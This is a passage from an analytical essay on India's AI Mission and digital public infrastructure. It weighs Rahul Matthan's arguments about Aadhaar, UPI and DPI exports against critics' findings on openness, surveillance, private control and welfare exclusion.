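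The policy behind AIKosh is older than the Mission. In 2019 the government set up an expert committee on non-personal data, meaning data that do not relate to an identifiable person, such as weather records or properly anonymised statistics. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired it. *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* (Mishra and Agarwal, 2026) describes the committee's two reports from 2020, which recommended a national law to open private companies' non-personal data to Indian businesses. The committee treated these data as a national resource and cited a constitutional principle that the state should distribute the community's material resources for the common good.

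Parliament never passed such a law. A later policy, still in draft, proposed an India Data Management Office to set standards and assemble anonymised datasets from government and private sources. AIKosh also aims to supply Indian developers with shared data, but without the general legal duty on companies that the committee wanted.

Mishra and Agarwal find some of these ideas innovative but strongly criticize the framework. They call it "techno-political" because the government built data-sharing systems through executive action instead of asking parliament to settle the rules first. The 2020 proposals gave communities a right to profit from data and a right to protection from harm, but had no rule for which prevails when they conflict. The proposals also left the duties of data intermediaries unclear and would have made companies disclose metadata, the descriptions of what their databases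 contain, with little regard for trade secrets.

Mishra and Agarwal's most serious objection is to the definition itself, because AI is making it easier to re-identify people in anonymised datasets. Even data that identify nobody can expose a group, as when eating habits or language reveal where members of a religious minority live. They say the Mission's plan for a data platform did not account for these privacy risks. They also doubt that open data would favour small Indian companies, because the largest technology firms have the most computing power and skill to exploit it.

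The best reply is that much of the useful material, such as soil maps and satellite images, carries little of this risk, unlike anonymised hospital records. AIKosh can also require registration or permission for sensitive datasets, and Mishra and Agarwal acknowledge that a policy-led approach is flexible. Their criticism applies much more strongly to datasets made from records about people, which need the kind of protection that DEPA's clean rooms try to provide.

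In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing power gets cheaper without public help, while chips become outdated within a few years. He sees India's languages as its advantage and thinks the Mission should spend more on recording them. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the Indian Institute of Science's research and development arm, similarly told Singh that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a limited collection of Indian-language text.

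A defender of the Mission could answer that a few years' head start is worth the money in a field that moves this fast, but that would be more persuasive if developers were using the chips. Spending on data has its own difficulties. Bhasha Daan, a government campaign asking the public to donate voice samples, has gathered fewer than 80,000 usable language samples, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. A common platform can make a dataset inexpensive to share, but it doesn't provide the paid work or the cooperation from speakers of the language needed to produce one.

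### The DPI framing in official policy

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, which Matthan helped to draft, made the link between AI and DPI official. He had called for a framework closer to India's interests in a January 2025 column, summarised in Ex Machina, and the guidelines moved towards one.

A white paper from the Principal Scientific Adviser, *Democratizing Access to AI Infrastructure*, went further in December 2025. As SFLC.in quotes it, the paper urges India to treat AI infrastructure as "a shared national resource" and lists good datasets, affordable computing and integration with DPI as ways to do so. But adding a voice assistant to a benefits system is a different project from supplying GPUs to the public, so the assistant's success would not show that the state should run the GPU pool.

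Kapur and Narayanan accept that investment in infrastructure can achieve a lot for its cost, especially in "lighter, more frugal forms". They object mainly to public funding for domestic models. They argue that open-source models often trail the best proprietary ones by only months, so governments should adapt them to local conditions instead of building their own. The Mission's defenders can cite its models' handling of language, since officials say some of them beat leading foreign models on regional tests, notably at understanding documents. But developers could have reached a similar result by adapting an open model, and a fair test would compare the two approaches at the same cost. Kapur and Narayanan's advice fits the GPU pool better, because adapting and running open models also takes computing power.

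SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights organisation, objects to the digital public infrastructure itself. It argues that Aadhaar, which was meant to reach people without identity documents, enrolled many people using documents they already had, and that failed authentication has cut some poor households off from food rations. It wants the government to establish what problems these people face, and whether AI can solve them, before adding AI to the same systems. This is a strong argument against hurried integration. A chatbot that explains a benefit in someone's own language cannot help her if her fingerprint still fails to authenticate. The argument is weaker against shared chips and datasets, because a researcher whom the Mission turns down loses time or money, which is less serious than losing food rations.

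The researcher Urvashi Aneja (2026) contends in *ALIGNING AI WITH THE PUBLIC INTEREST* that commercial and geopolitical pressure has weakened governments' will to regulate AI, that privacy has become less of a priority in the rush to "democratise" AI, and that India's techno-legal approach also falls short. Matthan's own theory suggests an answer, which is that a rule built into a system keeps working when politicians lose interest, whereas a statute needs a regulator willing to enforce it.

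But someone must first decide to build the rule in. The Mission controls access to subsidised chips, so it could make safety testing a condition of using them. The four criteria its committee uses to judge applications do not include safety testing. According to figures on veda.ng, roughly 0.2 per cent of the Mission's total budget is for safe and trusted AI.

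## Promotion abroad and criticism of the platforms at home

India began promoting DPI to other governments in earnest in 2023, when it held the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. Matthan took part in that campaign as the finance ministry's adviser and later defended the platforms against critics at home. India's main argument for copying the model is its own experience, so the criticism at home is directly relevant to the campaign abroad.

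### From a shared definition to a G20 declaration

Diplomats first needed an agreed description of what India was offering. In May 2023 Matthan published the Carnegie India essay with Keyzom Ngodup Massally of the UN Development Programme and Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India. The three wanted to give negotiators the language to define "an idea whose time has come". They described the approach as a combination of common technical design, governance partly built into code, and participation by private companies. They also proposed an international institution to agree on principles and train officials. Engineers from India and Estonia were then doing this work informally as they travelled.

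India's G20 task force on DPI took up similar terms, also naming three elements, including technology design and robust governance. IT for Change's *Recovering the 'public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2025) relies on the task force's 2024 report as a guide to official thinking, because no policy document explains the reasoning behind India's programme. Later work on Africa by the Carnegie Endowment cites Matthan's essay.

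The G20 leaders adopted their own definition of DPI in New Delhi in 2023. They described it as digital systems that public and private bodies build on open standards to deliver services across a society, and added that it should be accountable and respect personal data and privacy. Rajkotwala and Jadhav contrast this wording with the lack of such duties in Indian law.

In *Rule Makers*, a column from the end of May 2023, Matthan celebrated three endorsements of DPI in a fortnight, from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the European Union and the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia). He presented DPI as an alternative to both large technology companies and Chinese state control. He argued that India had always followed rules written elsewhere, most recently under pressure to copy European privacy law, and could now be among the "rule-makers instead of the rule-takers".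 But China belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members voted unanimously for India's proposal. Governments with very different views on surveillance could all endorse DPI, so their endorsements are weak evidence that they accept the safeguards Matthan associates with it.

Matthan was more sober in January 2025. In *Taking Stock*, he admitted that India's negotiators had congratulated themselves too early, since an agreement to consider DPI was hardly a success in itself. Brazil, which held the next G20 presidency, had its own priorities. Deployment was also difficult, because a government had to decide which department was in charge, design the system, hire companies to build it, connect it to older systems and supervise its introduction. Matthan thought this could be "next to impossible" for countries digitising for the first time, and favoured ready-made components that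 they could rent as a cloud service.

He then listed projects that had gone live. Madagascar's civil registration system operated in 525 communes, Zambia's identity checks covered a million people in health facilities, and a Liberian system for distributing bed nets had reached 7 million. Platforms for health campaigns in Mozambique and Nigeria together covered nearly 10 million. Matthan doesn't explain how much Indian software or advice contributed to these systems. India has since reported agreements with 24 countries, but none of these five is among them.

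### Signed agreements and working systems

India had signed memoranda with 10 countries by July 2024, according to ANI's *India shared its successful digital public infrastructure with 10 countries* (2024). Press Information Bureau's *India’s Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026) lists 24 countries as of February 2026, including Armenia, Kenya, Brazil and Malaysia. The agreements cover training, workshops, feasibility studies and pilots, according to IANS's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026), so an agreement may lead to no more than a study.

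Much less has reached construction. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it had signed an implementation agreement with Kenya for the DigiLocker document store, and that work on a basic version had begun in Cuba. The Kenyan agreement covers a pilot, according to News On AIR's *India and Kenya sign Implementation Framework Agreement for DigiLocker pilot project* (2026). Seven other countries, including Laos and Colombia, were still in talks, according to Dion Global's *India expands Digital Public Infrastructure partnerships to 24 Countries* (2026).

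A foreign ministry official quoted in Open Source For You's *MeitY, MEA Drive Global Rollout As 25 Nations Pilot India’s DPI* said that month that 25 nations were running pilots, a much higher figure. The article's examples mix pilots with arrangements for connecting existing systems. The statement to parliament is more specific, so it is a better guide.

The Press Information Bureau counted eight countries where UPI was live in March 2026, including France, Singapore and Nepal, but "live" here means that people can use UPI to send money across borders or pay foreign merchants. An Indian tourist who pays a shop in Paris through UPI is using India's system, and France has not had to build a similar one.

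On August 20, 2026, an Indian communications minister proposed that BRICS members share modular, open-source frameworks to avoid high licensing costs, according to IANS's *Digital public infrastructure key to sustainable development across Global South* (2026). BRICS is a group of 11 states that includes Brazil, Russia and China. *Stacking Up for Resilience*, a scholarly chapter, argues that exporting India's systems could strengthen citizens' trust in other democracies. But some BRICS governments are not democracies, and India cannot ensure that a government that adapts open-source software will keep its privacy protections.

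### The six-system study

Matthan (2024), in *In Favour of DPI*, answered the criticism that had grown since the G20 presidency. An August 2026 study by Shruti Trikanad, Divyank Katira, Anunay Kulshrestha and Gurshabad Grover provides the broadest test of several claims his column makes about how DPI works. The study examined Aadhaar's identity checks (eKYC), UPI, DigiLocker, Account Aggregators, the toll system FASTag and the bill-payment system Bharat Connect.

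They compared each system on ownership, governance, whether people can refuse to use it, economic incentives, data collection and use, openness, and security. They call these six dimensions, although the list has seven. Their evidence comes mainly from laws, regulations, press notices and official documentation, supplemented by research, news reports and company material. This method can establish who controls a system and what its rules permit, but not how often officials misuse data or how many people suffer harm.

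Some of their findings are as follows:

| System | Operator | Source code | Who can connect | Choice in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASTag | Two bodies with public and private shareholders | Closed | Banks that serve toll operators | Vehicles without it pay more |
| Aadhaar eKYC | Statutory authority | Closed | Approved organisations | Needed for welfare, phones and finance |
| DigiLocker | IT ministry | Unpublished | Organisations that complete onboarding | Optional for most uses |
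| Account Aggregator | Private companies with central bank licences | No central code; some open libraries | Licensed participants | Based on consent, with nudges during loan applications |
| Bharat Connect | For-profit subsidiary of the payments corporation | Core closed | Companies the corporation certifies | Optional, but the default for many bills |
| UPI | National Payments Corporation of India | Closed | Approved participants | Optional, but hard to avoid |

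### Public rules and private builders

Matthan denies that DPI turns governments into technology developers. He writes that in almost every case they only prescribe protocols and leave private companies to develop the products. UPI's competing apps and the Account Aggregators support this claim, but DigiLocker does not, because the IT ministry built and runs it.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) is a harder case because it combines the two roles. It writes UPI's rules, decides which companies may join and promotes its own payment app, BHIM, which competes with theirs. Rajkotwala and Jadhav report that an official committee found in 2016 that ten large banks held about three-quarters of NPCI's shares. The committee recommended wider ownership and a clear separation between running the infrastructure and regulating it, but its advice was not binding.

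NPCI also denies that it is a "public authority" under India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand official records. In *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?*, Reddy and Byadwal (2026) call this position untenable for a company that controls the country's digital payments. NPCI's owners include state-controlled banks, although the government itself holds no shares, according to CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania.

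Matthan and the critics largely agree that private organisations run much of the system, but disagree about whether that is desirable. Matthan trusts competition and sees public protocols as the way to align companies with national goals. Trikanad and colleagues want publicly controlled infrastructure, and object that private bodies perform even regulatory functions with little public scrutiny.

A rival app maker has no right to see why NPCI adopted a rule that hurts its business. NPCI's defenders can point to the 21.7 billion transactions UPI carried in January 2026, but that volume shows only that NPCI can run a network. The Carnegie essay supports the critics, because in it Matthan and his co-authors warned that powerful companies might capture the protocols and so wanted independent standards bodies to design them.

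Public participation is weaker still. None of the six systems had an active forum where the public could influence decisions. DigiLocker, Account Aggregators and Bharat Connect had held consultations, but both of DigiLocker's came after its launch, and Account Aggregators have had none since 2016. Matthan's column does not discuss participation, although his theory gives protocols much of the force of law, so it matters who writes them.

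### Open source for whom?

Matthan writes that most DPI solutions are also available as open source. His example is MOSIP, an identity platform developed in India that 17 countries were using by March 2024, with more than 100 million people registered. The Press Information Bureau now counts over 25 countries "adopting or exploring" MOSIP, a broader category than countries using it.

MOSIP supports the claim that India offers open software to other countries, but it doesn't show that India's own platforms are open. Aadhaar's central database and authentication software are closed, as is UPI's core software. UPI's technical specifications used to be public but no longer are. FOSS United, an Indian open-source group, asked NPCI in a letter to publish the core software and specifications so that other countries could build on UPI. Governments that adopt MOSIP can inspect its code, but they can't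 judge from Aadhaar's record in India how well MOSIP will perform.

In partial defence, Matthan argues that a country may choose to reserve its DPI for providers it approves, and that people coined the term partly to distinguish such systems from digital public goods, which anyone may use. Raghunath (2026), in *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)*, calls this argument provocative. The argument answers economists' complaint that DPI is not a public good in their sense. But the government describes its DPI as "an open and accessible network", so the argument does not answer the charge that India fails its own standard.

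Limiting who can send live payment instructions makes sense because a careless or dishonest participant could cause fraud, but that risk does not explain why outsiders cannot read the specifications. Trikanad and colleagues also find restrictions on functions that operators could safely open. The dispute is mainly factual, and NPCI could settle part of it by publishing the documents again.

### Legal principles in the design

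According to Matthan, every DPI solution contains legal principles such as individual autonomy and freedom of choice, so it will respect existing norms even without specific regulation. Account Aggregators give this claim some support, because they cannot read the data they carry. But Seth, Vitagliano and colleagues, in *A Governance Framework for Digital Public Infrastructure*, warn that operators may not put the stated principles into practice.

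Aadhaar shows the difficulty with freedom of choice. The government introduced it as voluntary, and the Supreme Court affirmed this in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Yet welfare agencies stopped offering other ways to claim benefits, as Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025) describes. Software that records a person's consent to an identity check cannot make an office accept a different document.

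In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, Banerjee (2026) argues that Aadhaar's eKYC does not clearly separate authentication, which proves who a person is, from authorisation, which is agreement to a particular transaction. He argues that this can make consent unclear, so a fingerprint given for one purpose could be used for another.

Officials maintained that Digi Yatra, an airport system based on facial recognition, kept passengers' data on their phones and shared it only with airports. In 2024 technical reporting alleged that the original app was also sending data to Amazon servers associated with the vendor. Rajkotwala and Jadhav say this took so long to discover because no one was required to commission an independent assessment before launch. The DPDP Act requires assessments and audits only from organisations that the government designates as "significant data fiduciaries",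 and an organisation does not gain that status simply by running DPI. A statutory definition of DPI could extend the duty to every such system, and outsiders could then check whether the code follows the principles.

### Dispersed data and surveillance

Matthan considers surveillance the most common objection to DPI. He replies that DPI leaves data with the organisations that already hold them and retrieves them only when needed, so a government would struggle to use it to watch people. He concedes that keeping data dispersed cannot stop a determined government, but thinks DPI is probably the worst surveillance tool it could choose.

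The reply fits Account Aggregators better than Aadhaar, which has a central biometric database. It also leaves out how easily separate records can be joined. Suppose a bank has records of a woman's payments, a toll operator has records of her car's movements and a phone company has records of her calls. If all three use the same identity number, an agency with legal access to each set of records can combine them without a central database. Trikanad and colleagues find that Indian DPI links data about activities that used to be separate, and that broad legal exemptions let the state obtain that data. They also find unclear limits on how long FASTag keeps records of vehicles' movements.

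As a safeguard, Aadhaar lets people give a temporary number, called a virtual ID, instead of their permanent one, but few services support it. Banerjee would go further and design separate identifiers for separate purposes. This would be somewhat less convenient, and a government could still find ways to match people, but it could no longer use the simplest method, which is to look for the same number.

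Whether DPI is the worst surveillance tool depends on what it is compared with. It is less useful to a repressive government than a single ministry database containing everything, but more useful than separate systems with no common identifier. The Carnegie essay makes the more defensible claim that dispersal reduces the risk. It also warns that without strong governance, DPI can "exclude and surveil people."

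CSIS's *Ten Years of UPI* describes the payment system as a growing record of behaviour, protected by data law with significant gaps. Companies can also exploit such records. Trikanad and colleagues report that bill payments made through Bharat Connect contribute to consumer credit profiles. Matthan is more comfortable with private use. When the Aadhaar authority began restoring companies' access to its authentication system in early 2025, he hoped new identity services would follow, according to the Ex Machina archive. A lender's use of bill payments could help someone with no credit history but also expose her to unwanted profiling, so people who agree on what the system does can still disagree about whether it should be used that way.

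### Do layers protect democratic safeguards?

Matthan's most ambitious claim is that if a democratic government builds DPI and then loses power to a repressive one, the new government would find it increasingly difficult to remove the principles built into the system. He calls this an "effective inoculation" and argues that it works because each new layer depends on the principles in the layers below.

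Foundations are hard to change once other systems depend on them, and this preserves bad design choices as well as good ones. Every bank, phone company and welfare office that relies on Aadhaar's permanent number makes that number more expensive to replace with separate identifiers.

Matthan's own theory of regulation also counts against the claim. If regulators can change policy by adjusting a protocol, a repressive government can too. It could leave the payment and identity systems intact while widening access to their data or making their use compulsory.

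India's change of government in 2014 was a limited test of whether the technical layers could keep Aadhaar voluntary. The Bharatiya Janata Party had opposed Aadhaar before it won the election. In office, it required Aadhaar for more services and opened it to private companies, and in 2016 it passed the necessary law as a "money bill", which avoided a vote in the upper house. The layers did not keep Aadhaar voluntary, and its growing use made it harder to refuse. This does not prove that the government was repressive, and many officials defended Aadhaar as a way to reduce corruption.

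### People whom the systems exclude

The most direct evidence on people who lose benefits because of Aadhaar checks comes from the state of Jharkhand, where economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the food-ration programme. According to Banerjee, their 2020 working paper found less corruption, but also that 1.5 to 2 million people could not collect rations they were owed during at least part of the rollout.

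Not all of them necessarily lost their rations permanently, but even a short interruption is serious for a family that depends on them. Other economists reject the favourable part of the finding and describe the reform as "pain without gain".

The best evidence for biometric payments is a randomised trial covering about 19 million people in Andhra Pradesh, which found that biometric smartcards reduced delays and theft in welfare payments. The smartcard programme began three years before Aadhaar and used a separate state database, which suggests that biometric checks can help without one identifier for every service.

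The government credits its payment reforms with saving over Rs 4.31 trillion between 2015 and March 2024. Such totals are hard to interpret. The economist Reetika Khera traced one widely cited estimate and found that the amount of money transferred had been confused with the amount of fraud prevented. A shorter list of beneficiaries can also mean that officials removed eligible people. An identity check cannot detect a shopkeeper who confirms the right customer and then gives her too little grain.

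The claim that Aadhaar prevents duplicate identities is also less certain than commonly assumed. The claim was central to the Supreme Court's reasoning when it upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one in 2018. India's national auditor later found that the widely quoted accuracy figure of 99.9 per cent came from the Aadhaar authority itself, and that people could still obtain more than one number. Comparing each of 1.4 billion people with all the others would take about 10¹⁸ comparisons, so software that wrongly matched one pair in a trillion would produce about a million false matches. The authority sorts fingerprints into groups to avoid most of these comparisons, but Banerjee notes that this reduces the computation needed without making the matching itself more accurate.

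Some of this dispute is factual, and independent access to the data could narrow it. Another part is a judgement about how many eligible people a government may turn away to stop fraud, which better measurement would inform but not settle.

Complaint systems could reduce the harm if they worked across institutions. For *Digital Public Infrastructure Is Supposed To Be Interoperable*, Porteous, Luciano and colleagues (2026) examined complaint handling in 15 systems in India, Brazil, South Africa, Benin and Ethiopia by reviewing documents, interviewing operators and testing complaint channels as "mystery shoppers". They found that even India's and Brazil's relatively strong arrangements could not track a problem from one institution to another. If a pension fails to arrive because of an identity error, the pensioner may have to complain separately to the identity authority, the bank and the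 welfare office, even though technical standards connect these bodies for payments.

### Replies to the criticism

Neither Matthan nor the government appears to have responded publicly to the six-system study. Three months earlier, India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, had acknowledged problems with digital access, data governance and cyber security, according to Rediff's *Digital Access, Data Governance Remain Challenges For India's DPI* (2026).

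Matthan has been similarly realistic about security, saying in an interview with Iyer (2023), *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, that data breaches could only be mitigated, not eliminated. Trikanad and colleagues find that operators draw their security boundaries around the core systems and leave out the outside companies that connect to them, where most breaches happen. Mitigation would therefore have to start with those companies.
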